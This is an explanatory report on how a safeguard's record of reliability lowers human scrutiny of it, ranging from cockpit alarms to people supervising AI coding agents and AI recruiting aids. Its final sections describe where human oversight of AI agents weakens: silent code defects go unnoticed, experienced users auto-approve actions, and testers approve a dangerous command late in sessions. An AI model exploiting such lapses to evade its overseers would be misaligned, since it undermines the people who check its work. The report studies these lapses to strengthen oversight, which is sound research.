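# How a safety measure's reputation for reliability reduces the scrutiny it receives

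## What does it mean for a safeguard to be trusted, and for scrutiny to fall?

A safeguard is anything meant to prevent or reveal harm, such as an alarm, a filter, a test, a monitor, or a human check. Safeguards wear out and go out of date, so someone has to check the safeguard as well as the thing it protects. Since the 1970s, engineers and psychologists have worried that this checking declines once a safeguard has worked well for a long time. When the safeguard then fails, the people who depend on it may not find out until harm occurs. Much of the early research came from aviation, but the same worry applies to chemical plants, computer security, and the tests and monitors that companies use on artificial intelligence (AI).

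A safeguard's reputation for reliability is the shared belief that it works, usually based on a record without known failures. Scrutiny is all the effort people spend on checking the safeguard itself, including watching, auditing, testing, maintaining and keeping backups. This report examines the claim that a good reputation lowers scrutiny. Some reduction is sensible, since nobody can check everything all the time, but it becomes a problem when scrutiny falls further than the record justifies.

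### A smoke alarm that has never sounded

A hypothetical apartment house has one smoke alarm in the stairwell. The alarm has not sounded in the six years it has been there, and the tenants think it is a good one.

A miss is a harmful case that a safeguard fails to flag, such as a fire that doesn't set off a smoke alarm. A false alarm is a harmless case that it flags, such as burnt toast that sets off the alarm. A safeguard's detection rate, which machine learning researchers also call recall, is the share of harmful cases that it flags. A smoke alarm that catches eight fires out of ten has a detection rate of 80%. False alarms don't affect this rate, so an alarm that rang constantly would score 100%.

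Designers can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) built two versions of a warning device for student pilots. The pilots kept a cursor on target while the device warned them of aircraft on a collision course. The first version caught 36 of 46 conflicts (78%) and gave false alarms in 10 of 34 harmless encounters. The second, which had a lower alarm threshold, caught 42 of the 46 conflicts (91%) but gave false alarms in 16 of the 34 harmless encounters.

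Suppose the stairwell alarm's battery died in the second year. The alarm would be as quiet as before. This is a silent failure, a loss of function that produces no signal of its own. In a house without fires, six quiet years are equally consistent with a working alarm and a dead one.

Silent failures happen in well-engineered systems too. In May 1976 the radar data processing at Miami's air traffic control center stopped for five minutes. The "display frozen" indication also failed, and the screens kept showing an apparently normal picture (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*). Autopilots of the period could disengage so gently that the crew didn't notice. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, describe a Boeing 707 whose autopilot disengaged at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic; the aircraft lost 30,000 feet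 before the crew recovered it.

A monitor is a safeguard that watches a system in use and flags suspect behaviour. The smoke alarm is one, and so is a program that reads an AI agent's actions and passes the worrying ones to a person. An evaluation is a test of an AI model that measures a capability, a tendency or the strength of a protection. For instance, testers might send a chatbot several hundred dangerous requests and count how many it answers. An evaluation can fail silently as well. If the test questions were in the model's training data, the test still produces a score that looks like any other.

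### Where the idea came from

The Miami report reached NASA through its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976 to let pilots, controllers and others report hazards confidentially. The system's staff defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may result in "non-vigilance based on an unjustified ...", a definition that Gawron (2019) quotes in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review of the research. Later writers often credit the wording to the 1976 report by Billings and colleagues, which does not contain it. Because the assumption must be "unjustified", a pilot who has good reason to assume that the instruments work is not complacent.

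Wiener and Curry turned the worry into testable questions. They suspected that the relation between reliability and vigilance was nonlinear. Crews who work with very unreliable equipment expect faults and become good at handling them, while very reliable equipment seldom calls for that skill. They thought it plausible that the danger might lie in between, with equipment that works often enough to seem highly reliable but fails often enough to matter. In 1980 the evidence was mostly anecdotal, such as a letter from an airline's flight training manager who had seen "inactivity or complacency" in good first officers after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. The airline doubled these officers' en-route training time when they moved to command training on an older type of aircraft. Laboratory experiments have since shown that people detect fewer failures in an automatic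 system that has been consistently reliable.

The classic statement came three years later, in the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerned industrial control rooms. Designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave that operator to make sure the automation works. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so the designer adds an automatic alarm. Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm is not working properly. The operator is unlikely to notice, because operators do not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time.

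Her remedies were modest. She accepted that rare events might call for "alarms on alarms", and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". This is difficult because a controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault hides the fault until it is unmanageable. She rejected making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of her paper with case studies from three domains, reports that technology has brought large gains in speed and reliability, but that the same ironies remain and some new ones have appeared.

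### How scrutiny falls

Bainbridge's operators looked less, which is the form of reduced scrutiny that psychologists have studied most. They call it automation complacency, which means monitoring an automatic system less than the situation requires and so missing its failures. The related term automation bias means using an automatic aid's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. A tenant shows automation bias if he smells something odd at midnight, notes that the alarm is quiet and goes back to bed.

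Audits can stop, as when the landlord no longer presses the test button. They can also continue as a formality. Control-room operators traditionally had to keep a written log to hold their attention on a steady process, but Bainbridge remarked that people can copy down numbers without taking them in. An inspector who counted log entries would therefore not notice that operators had stopped paying attention.

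Sometimes the safeguard stays the same but the checks around it disappear. Suppose a porter used to walk the corridors of the apartment house at night, and the landlord cancelled the round because the building has an alarm. The alarm is unchanged, but its failure would now do far more harm. Wiener and Curry asked about the same shift when they wondered under what conditions a warning system meant as a backup becomes the crew's primary device.

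People also suppress alerts, which means muting, filtering or exempting a class of warnings so that nobody sees them. The landlord might disconnect an old heat detector in the boiler room because its readings keep conflicting with the alarm he trusts. Or he might ignore the trusted alarm's low-battery chirp because that alarm has never given trouble. In computing, a trusted tool can also cause damage itself. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows machines.

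Maintenance lapses most easily where failures are silent, because nobody notices them and calls a mechanic. Nowlan and Heap (1978), in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, reduced all scheduled maintenance to four kinds of task: inspecting an item for signs that it is about to fail, reworking it before it reaches an age limit, discarding it before such a limit, and looking for failures that have already happened without the operating crew noticing. An alarm needs this last kind of inspection more than most equipment does, because it does nothing visible on an ordinary day, but a reputation for never failing makes the inspection look unnecessary.

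### The alarm that nobody believes

People can also stop paying attention to a safeguard because it has a reputation for being unreliable. Wiener and Curry wrote that people had long been known to ignore an alarm once experience has shown that it may be false. They saw this happening with some cockpit alarms, including the ground proximity warning, which tells pilots that they are about to hit terrain. In a 1976 report printed by Billings and colleagues, an airline pilot described the device as immensely valuable but added that "it only takes a few malfunctions" to put real doubt in a pilot's mind.

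Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish misuse, which is overreliance on automation and can lead to failures of monitoring, from disuse, which is neglect of automation and is commonly caused by false alarms. They traced many of those false alarms to designers who set the threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. For example, suppose a smoke alarm catches 90% of fires and sounds falsely on only 1% of days without one, in a building that has a fire on one day in a thousand. Over 10,000 days, it catches 9 of 10 fires and sounds about 100 false alarms. Roughly 11 of every 12 alarms are therefore false, even though the device is quite accurate by most standards.

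The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished reliance from compliance, and Wickens and Colcombe used the distinction in their cockpit study. Reliance means trusting that all is well while an alarm is silent, and compliance means acting when it sounds. Too much reliance is the problem when a safeguard has a good reputation, whereas false alarms reduce compliance. The same device can cause both problems. Lowering the threshold makes the alarm a nuisance that people are slow to answer, but they trust its silence more because they know how readily it goes off.

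Meyer's account also predicts that reliance falls as misses accumulate, but this depends on people finding out about the misses. Participants in an experiment can do so because the aircraft are on the screen. When a safeguard fails silently, people may not find out, and their trust then does not fall.

People sometimes act on an alarm despite its history of false warnings. In November 1976, a stall warning went off during a takeoff at Denver. Both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on takeoff before, and airspeed and pitch looked normal, but they treated the alarm as real and aborted the takeoff. The warning was false, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, injuring some of the passengers.

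Too little trust and too much trust can both lead people to suppress alerts, so the two are easy to confuse afterwards. A guard might mute a detector because it gives false alarms every night and he has come to believe that its alarms mean nothing. He might also mute it because a newer system covers the building and he believes that system would catch any real threat. Cutting false alarms would help in the first case but might do harm in the second, since a quieter and more accurate system gives people even more reason not to check it.

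### Trust or ordinary neglect?

"Complacency" is a convenient word for investigators to use after an accident, but doubts about it are nearly as old as the research. Earl Wiener, who co-wrote the 1980 paper, asked in the title of a 1981 talk whether the term was useful for air safety. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation consultancy, quotes a definition from the talk in which complacency comes from "the very things that should prevent accidents", such as experience and training. If good training and bad training can both explain a crash, the explanation tells us little. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that the word blames the operator for what may be poor system design. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, went further, arguing that the concept replaces one label with another, cannot be proved wrong, and gets applied to situations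 it was never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to measure what people do instead of inferring states of mind. The aviation safety reference SKYbrary's *Complacency* still marks the term as disputed.

Statistics based on the label have the same problem. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified accidents and incidents involving track workers back to 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them, but Aerossurance warned that the category might be a convenient label. More detailed categories can give a different result. Gawron describes an analysis by Debra Jones and Mica Endsley of 143 incidents reported to NASA between 1986 and 1992, in which failure to monitor was the largest problem. When Jones and Endsley examined why the pilots had failed to monitor, the most frequent reason was distraction by another task, and over-reliance on automation was a separate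 category.

A lapse therefore supports the claim about reputation only if there is evidence that people checked less because the safeguard had a good record, and if money, forgetfulness or general neglect would not explain the lapse equally well. If every check in the building lapsed in the month the budget shrank, for example, the budget is the more likely cause. Good evidence would be a memo that cites the clean record as the reason for skipping an audit, or testimony to that effect from the people involved. A comparison can also be good evidence, such as when a team kept testing a device it distrusted but stopped testing one it trusted. An experiment that varies only the safeguard's record is better still.

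The test excludes some famous cases. On 29 December 1972, an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was approaching Miami at night when a landing gear light failed to come on. While the captain and first officer struggled to reassemble the lamp, the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft sank in a slow spiral into the Everglades. An altitude chime sounded in the cockpit, but nobody reacted. Wiener and Curry cite the crash as an example of an autopilot that failed too gracefully, while Gawron cites it as an example of task distraction. The crash is good evidence about silent failure, but it is poor evidence that a reputation for reliability reduces scrutiny, because distraction explains the crew's lapse at least as well as too much trust in the autopilot does.

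A railway near miss at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, in May 2015 comes closer. A team of track workers had walked back from their site safely with trains still running, and after lunch they assumed they could do it again without having the line blocked. According to the investigators' account, quoted by Aerossurance, all of them later agreed that complacency was a factor. The workers gave their earlier success as their reason, which is the kind of testimony the test requires. But they had used no safeguard on the earlier walk, so its success gave them no reason to trust one.

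## Do people watch a reliable automatic monitor less closely?

Accident investigators can rarely separate the effect of trust in a safeguard from that of distraction, fatigue or a tight budget, but experimenters can because they control how well the safeguard works and count what people miss. Experiments since the early 1990s have found that busy people catch few of an automatic monitor's failures when its behavior stays the same over time. The evidence that a good record in particular makes people less watchful is weaker, and other causes can produce the same misses.

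### The engine monitor

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people worked on a simple flight simulation. In the first, over four 30-minute sessions, participants had to keep a drifting target centred by hand, manage the fuel in a set of tanks and watch the engine gauges, all at the same time. An automatic routine also monitored the gauges and corrected any engine malfunctions it detected, so participants had to step in only when it missed one.

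In the first experiment, participants had other tasks to do while they and an automatic routine monitored gauges for malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The routine consistently caught 14 (87.5%) for some participants and 9 (about 56%) for others. For the rest, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants with the switching routine detected 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose routine stayed at one level detected only 33%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task, and participants caught nearly every malfunction the routine missed, whatever its reliability.

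The 33% figure comes from a comparison between constant and changing reliability, though writers often cite it as proof that people stop watching reliable automation. Over two hours, a routine that always caught 14 malfunctions in 16 would miss 24, and one that always caught 9 would miss 84. A routine that switched between these two rates would miss 54, which is the average of the two. When Parasuraman and colleagues compared the high and low constant levels, they found no statistically significant difference. People watched a routine that missed nearly half the malfunctions about as badly as one that missed an eighth of them. But the groups were small, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

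Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) reported that difference using a similar set-up. People caught fewer failures when the routine was consistently good than when it was consistently poor. May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) had already found that people detected more failures as reliability fell, though even with an unreliable routine they did worse than people who watched the gauges with no automation. These less famous results are better evidence about reputation than the 1993 headline figure because they compare a good record with a bad one.

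### A monitor that fails once

Even the more reliable routine in the 1993 experiment failed about every five minutes, whereas a smoke alarm can stay quiet for six years. Some researchers therefore let the automation fail only once. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) placed a single failure either early or late in a 30-minute session. People doing several tasks often missed it, especially when it came late. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested whether people could detect a single failure over three sessions while flying by hand and monitoring several simulated aircraft displays. In the dissertation *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, Bailey (2004) concluded that complex tasks and long experience may "severely impair" people's ability to notice unexpected states in a highly reliable system.

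Experiments on how people handle an unexpected failure are expensive, because each participant can be surprised only once. People handle the first failure they see in a system much worse than later ones, which researchers call the first-failure effect.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) measured the effect and varied the length of the automation's good record. In the experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis, which the students could verify by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid was not perfect and told them always to cross-check it. The aid gave 5 correct diagnoses to half of the students and 20 to the other half, then gave a wrong one at the end of the run. Half of each group had also seen it fail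 at the start.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Had never seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis | 3 of 22 |
| Had seen it fail once | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of the students who had never seen a failure, 20.4% accepted the wrong diagnosis, against 4.5% of those who had seen one. The length of the good record made no significant difference, and the students with the longer record made slightly fewer errors. This is some evidence against the idea that trust builds steadily with every success. It fits better with a simpler account, in which people trust the aid from the start until they see it fail. However, these results rest on only 11 errors, and the longer condition lasted two hours, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of years of success.

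Among students who worked the full two hours, those who had seen a failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis, and the others opened 92.0%. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened every one, but four of them seemed not to have taken in what they saw. Someone auditing the log of their clicks would have concluded that all five had done their job, much as Bainbridge feared with control-room logs.

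Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, ran a larger experiment on what happens when one automatic aid backs up another. They gave 192 people a simulated air traffic control task. One aid highlighted aircraft that were on course to conflict and left the person to separate them. The other resolved conflicts by itself. Some participants had one aid and some had both, and the automation failed once.

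The baseline group had only the resolving aid, which failed. People who also had a working highlighter noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. But the miss rate was 15 points higher than the baseline when the highlighter failed as well, and 42 points higher when the highlighter was the only aid and failed. Bowden and colleagues think participants had come to rely on the highlighting to tell them where to look. If they are right, adding a second safeguard can leave people worse off when both fail.

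### Pilots, controllers and where they look

Most of these participants were students with a few hours of practice. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that automation complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices. It found complacency when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as in the 1993 experiment.

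Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The aid improved their performance when it worked. But when it failed to flag a conflict, the controllers detected that conflict less often than they did without the aid, and those who missed it had looked at the radar display less. This is fairly direct evidence that a safeguard can reduce the attention people give to what it protects.

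Pilots, too, sometimes look at the right instrument without taking in the information. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the gaze of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots checked basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than the indicators that show what the autopilot is doing. They often failed to notice when the autopilot changed mode, and sometimes they looked at the indicator without working out what it implied. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) is part of newer work that uses eye movements to tell these two states apart in people who supervise automation.

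The eye-tracking study of the 747 pilots found that monitoring was sparse, but it did not vary the autopilot's reliability, so it can't show that a good record was the cause. A meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Manzey and Li has the same limitation, because the experiments it pooled varied how much of a task was automated. According to slides published by the National Academies, people look less at a process as automation does more of the work. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an exception, an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which people with the most automated aid spent more time checking its diagnoses, although differences in time pressure and practice make the result hard to interpret.

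### How much does trust explain?

If a reputation for reliability reduces scrutiny by increasing trust, people who say they trust a monitor more should catch fewer of its failures. The evidence for this is mixed. Several studies have found that trust ratings predict how often people use a tool, and Bailey and Scerbo found that people who trusted the automation more also monitored it less well. But in the spacecraft experiment, students who had seen no failure grew more trusting over the first three half-hour blocks, while their checking did not change significantly.

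Two recent experiments produced conflicting results. Griffiths and colleagues repeatedly asked people how much they trusted an automated system, then measured how quickly they took over when it failed. When a person's trust rose by one point, that person took almost ten seconds longer to respond, and the effect was strongest in people who were trusting to begin with. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports a follow-up that found no effect of trust.

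Researchers have also tested whether some people are more prone to complacency than others. Gawron describes a study of 40 students in which those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire were worse at monitoring. However, scores on the questionnaire also correlated strongly with proneness to boredom (0.60) and with everyday lapses such as forgetting why one has entered a room (0.71). The high scorers may therefore be people who are easily bored or absent-minded, whatever they think of automation.

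An aid's reliability does not always affect how well people catch its errors. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), people with a highly reliable aid were not significantly worse overall at rejecting its bad advice than people with a less reliable one. They were worse only when the aid showed the most detail about its reasoning, and the difference was modest. A convincing explanation from an aid that is usually right may make checking seem less necessary, even though it gives users more to inspect.

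*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) suggests that people under a heavy workload might stop tracking how well automation is performing and rely on their earlier opinion of it. A system could then keep its good reputation after its performance declined. This is a conjecture, because participants in that experiment had only one task.

### Rare failures are hard to see anyway

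Another explanation is that a good monitor leaves few failures to find, and people are bad at finding rare things whether or not automation is involved.

People miss more targets in a search when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this with a task modelled on airport baggage screening, in which volunteers looked for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. The effect arises partly because searchers who rarely find anything give up sooner, and partly because they want stronger evidence before they report a target.

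Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many of these misses were slips of the finger by people who had got used to pressing "no". When they let participants correct their last answer, the effect mostly disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people searching more realistic baggage images kept missing rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

The low-prevalence effect could account for some of the evidence on automation. In the engine experiments, a routine that catches 14 of 16 malfunctions leaves two for the person to find, whereas one that catches 9 leaves seven. When people find a smaller share of the two than of the seven, the reason might be that the remaining malfunctions are rarer, rather than that people trust the better routine more. The same applies to the single-failure experiments, where there is only one failure to find.

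Competing tasks and past experience clearly matter as well as the rarity of failures. In 1993, people whose automatic routine always missed seven malfunctions in 16 had plenty of failures to find and still did badly. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures, even when failures were rare. In the spacecraft experiment, one early failure changed how people behaved for the next two hours, although it hardly changed how common failures were.

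The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people miss the monitor's failures because they trust it, it may help to show them those failures or correct their opinion of it. If they miss failures because failures are rare, even people who think poorly of the monitor will miss them, and they need more targets to find. Airport screening authorities add targets by inserting images of fake weapons into the stream of real bags.

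### What has restored attention

Varying the monitor's reliability improves detection in the laboratory, as the 82% detection rate showed. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) repeated the comparison with 12 people and again found good detection when reliability varied and poor detection when it was constant. But nobody would deliberately make a real safeguard less reliable for ten minutes in every twenty, so this remedy is mostly of theoretical interest.

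Letting people see failures during training is more practical. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to use the same kind of diagnostic aid as in the spacecraft experiment. They told everyone that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail. Those who did checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, although not completely. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, about a fifth of all participants followed it. Manzey and colleagues report that the figure reached 75% in a related experiment. Most of the people who were fooled had not checked properly.

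Handing the task back to people for a while also helps. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used the engine monitor again and let the automation run for 40 minutes, and everyone detected few of its failures. Some participants then took over the gauges for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards, they detected significantly more failures than people who had never taken over. It made little difference whether everyone in a group took a turn or only those whose monitoring had been poor. In *Teaming With Technology*, a wider meta-analysis, Johnson (2025) found that automation that shifts work between people and machines as conditions change lowered workload and moderately improved performance.

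Having people take a turn at the task manually has the advantage of not making the safeguard any worse. It also keeps their skills in use, which was one of Bainbridge's concerns. However, the evidence covers only the rest of a laboratory session after the manual turn, so a plant manager cannot use it to decide whether to schedule such turns every hour or every month.

### What has not worked

More practice with the automation does not cure complacency, according to the 2010 review. In the early experiments the gauges sat at the edge of the screen, so people may not have looked there. Singh and colleagues moved the gauges to the centre in their 1997 experiment, but people with a constant routine still monitored it poorly.

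The same review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is slightly too strong. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow an automatic instruction that other instruments contradicted. It did not reduce errors in which people failed to respond to a problem because the automation had not alerted them. This second kind of error is more worrying for anyone who depends on an alarm, since a broken alarm usually fails to sound.

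Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to overlook a problem that the automation had failed to detect, and as likely to follow the automation when it was wrong. People often make less effort when they share a task, because each can assume that someone else is paying attention. If both crew members also treat the automation as an attentive colleague, adding a second person may do little except divide the responsibility further.

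Warnings did not work reliably either. Everyone in the spacecraft experiment was warned, but being told that a safeguard can fail seems to affect people less than seeing it fail.

### Is complacency the right explanation?

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) answered Dekker and Hollnagel's charge that complacency is an untestable folk model. They defended several concepts that had drawn the same criticism, including trust in automation, workload and situation awareness. They argued that researchers can measure these states through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, and can distinguish them from performance. If so, it would not be circular to blame a missed fault on complacency, because a complacent person could still notice a fault by luck and an attentive person could miss one.

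The reply is persuasive about good laboratory work. Reichenbach and colleagues defined complacency by the share of necessary readings that a person opened, and measured errors separately. They could then find that nearly half of the people who made the error had not been complacent in this sense, which would be impossible if complacency merely meant missing the failure. The reply is much less persuasive about accident reports, where nobody recorded what the operators looked at. Even in the laboratory, calling someone complacent requires a standard for how much checking is enough, so a low detection rate alone does not prove that a person looked less than was reasonable.

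Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, accept that people sometimes miss more when a computer helps them, but deny that "over-reliance" is always the reason. Their main example is breast cancer screening, in which specialists examine X-ray images and decide whether to recall a woman for further tests, while a computer tool marks areas they might have overlooked. Earlier studies had found that on average the tool either helped or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced errors for some specialists on some cases and increased them for others. Some of the added errors came from specialists who said they did not trust the tool.

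They describe several ways this could happen. A sensitive tool produces many false prompts, and a reader who has to explain each one away has less time and attention for the rest of the image. If a correct prompt sits among a cluster of obviously wrong ones, the reader may dismiss them all and miss a cancer that the tool had marked. The reader does not rely too much on the tool in either case.

A reader might also become less cautious about borderline cases. Someone who would have recalled a woman because of a doubtful shadow may now wait to see whether the tool marks it, and let the case go if it doesn't. This can be sensible, since a clinic that recalls too many healthy women cannot care properly for the sick ones, and the reader may miss fewer cancers overall. But the reader will miss some cancers that they would have caught without the tool.

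Finally, even people who don't think a tool is reliable may hand over responsibility to it simply because it is there, especially when a case is difficult and they have no better source of information. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon made a similar point about busy operators, who may know that an aid is imperfect but depend on it anyway to save their attention for other work.

These alternatives matter for the claim about reputation because in each case a person misses something when the safeguard stays quiet or gets it wrong, so they are hard to tell apart from the outside. They also need different remedies. Requiring readers to record a provisional decision before they see any prompts should help if they have been searching the images less carefully because they expect the tool to do it. But the extra step takes time, and Alberdi and colleagues warn that it could make matters worse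 if readers are missing things because they are already in a hurry.

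## Does the same thing happen when people supervise AI systems?

Errors in an AI system's work can be harder to spot than a needle leaving the normal range on an engine gauge. The supervisor usually has to judge a finished piece of work, such as a computer program or a hiring recommendation, which may look right even when it is wrong. Recent studies show that people miss many of these errors, often while feeling confident. There is weaker evidence that an AI system's good record makes people careless, and some researchers worry more about people interfering with systems that outperform them.

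### Code that passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people with at least basic Python skills as they worked with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs on its own. They each did six short tasks, in two rounds of three. Each task came with automatic checks that the code had to pass, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task and had an obvious defect in another, which made the checks fail. In the third, it had a silent defect that the checks missed, so participants had to find it themselves.

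Participants missed 43 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied checks, but the extra work was often too general to help. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the mistake, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code might not. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they didn't realise what it meant, like the students in the spacecraft experiment who opened the right readings without taking them in.

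Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. This suggests that a single success may be enough to make people relax again, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But the 11 tasks came from only six people. Overall, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before the round's visible failure (39%) as after it (40%).

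The 9% figure is also suspiciously low, because detection should have returned to about 39% if the effect of a failure had just worn off. The 39% is not a clean baseline either, since half of those tasks came in the second round, after everyone had seen a visible failure in the first. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right.

The experiment did not vary the agent's record, so it cannot show that a good record caused the misses. The researchers' earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users are more relevant to that claim. One user described examining a system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they checked less when they were short of time or the task didn't matter much.

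### Recruiters with better and worse AI

An older field experiment, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, did vary how accurate the AI was. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken a maths test in an international survey, so he could score each decision. Some recruiters worked alone. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% or almost always, and were told how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, and the other 32 counted.

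Dell'Acqua expected the better AI to make people lazier, and built a simple model to explain why. Suppose that checking an application carefully takes the recruiter some effort, C, but guarantees the right decision. After seeing the AI's signal, the recruiter estimates the probability that the applicant is good enough, and checks only if that probability lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, for example, the recruiter checks when the probability is between 10% and 90%. A more precise AI pushes more estimates close to 0 or 1, so the recruiter checks fewer applications. The final decisions can therefore become less accurate at first as the AI improves, and they become more accurate again only when the AI is accurate enough without the recruiter's checks.

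The table shows the main results for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The figures for each kind of AI are the average for recruiters who worked alone plus the estimated effect of that AI.

| Accuracy of the AI | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

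Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many sections of each application they opened. Recruiters with no AI spent about as long as those with the 85% AI, so the time difference arose mainly because the worse AI slowed people down and perhaps made them more careful.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's claim that the better AI led to worse judgments rests mainly on a second measure, a 10-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Recruiters without AI scored 7.08 on average. The worse AI raised this by about 0.3 and the better one by about 0.1. The difference between the two AIs was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

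Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the result on time. He also points out that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI. One group read that the company was "very pleased" with the better AI, which made "a few" mistakes, and the other that it was "pleased" with the worse AI, which made "some mistakes". The different descriptions make it hard to know what caused the effect, but they also make the experiment more useful as a test of reputation. Recruiters had only eight practice applications with the AI, in which the better one would make about one mistake and the worse one about two, so they probably relied mostly on what the company had told them.

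### Less scrutiny, or a different kind?

Experiments last an hour or two, whereas people may use a coding agent for months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asked users to approve each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

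Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they weren't just checking less as they came to trust it. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but they let it work and step in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step.

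The increase in interruptions is weak evidence for this. People who approve each action can correct the agent by refusing one, so they seldom need to interrupt, whereas people who have turned on automatic approval can correct it mid-task only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people paid less attention. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

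Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The people who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start, since those who disliked the agent probably gave up sooner. To tell whether scrutiny fell, we would need to know how many of the agent's errors people caught, which neither approvals nor interruptions measure.

A later trial measured this, at least for one kind of error. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

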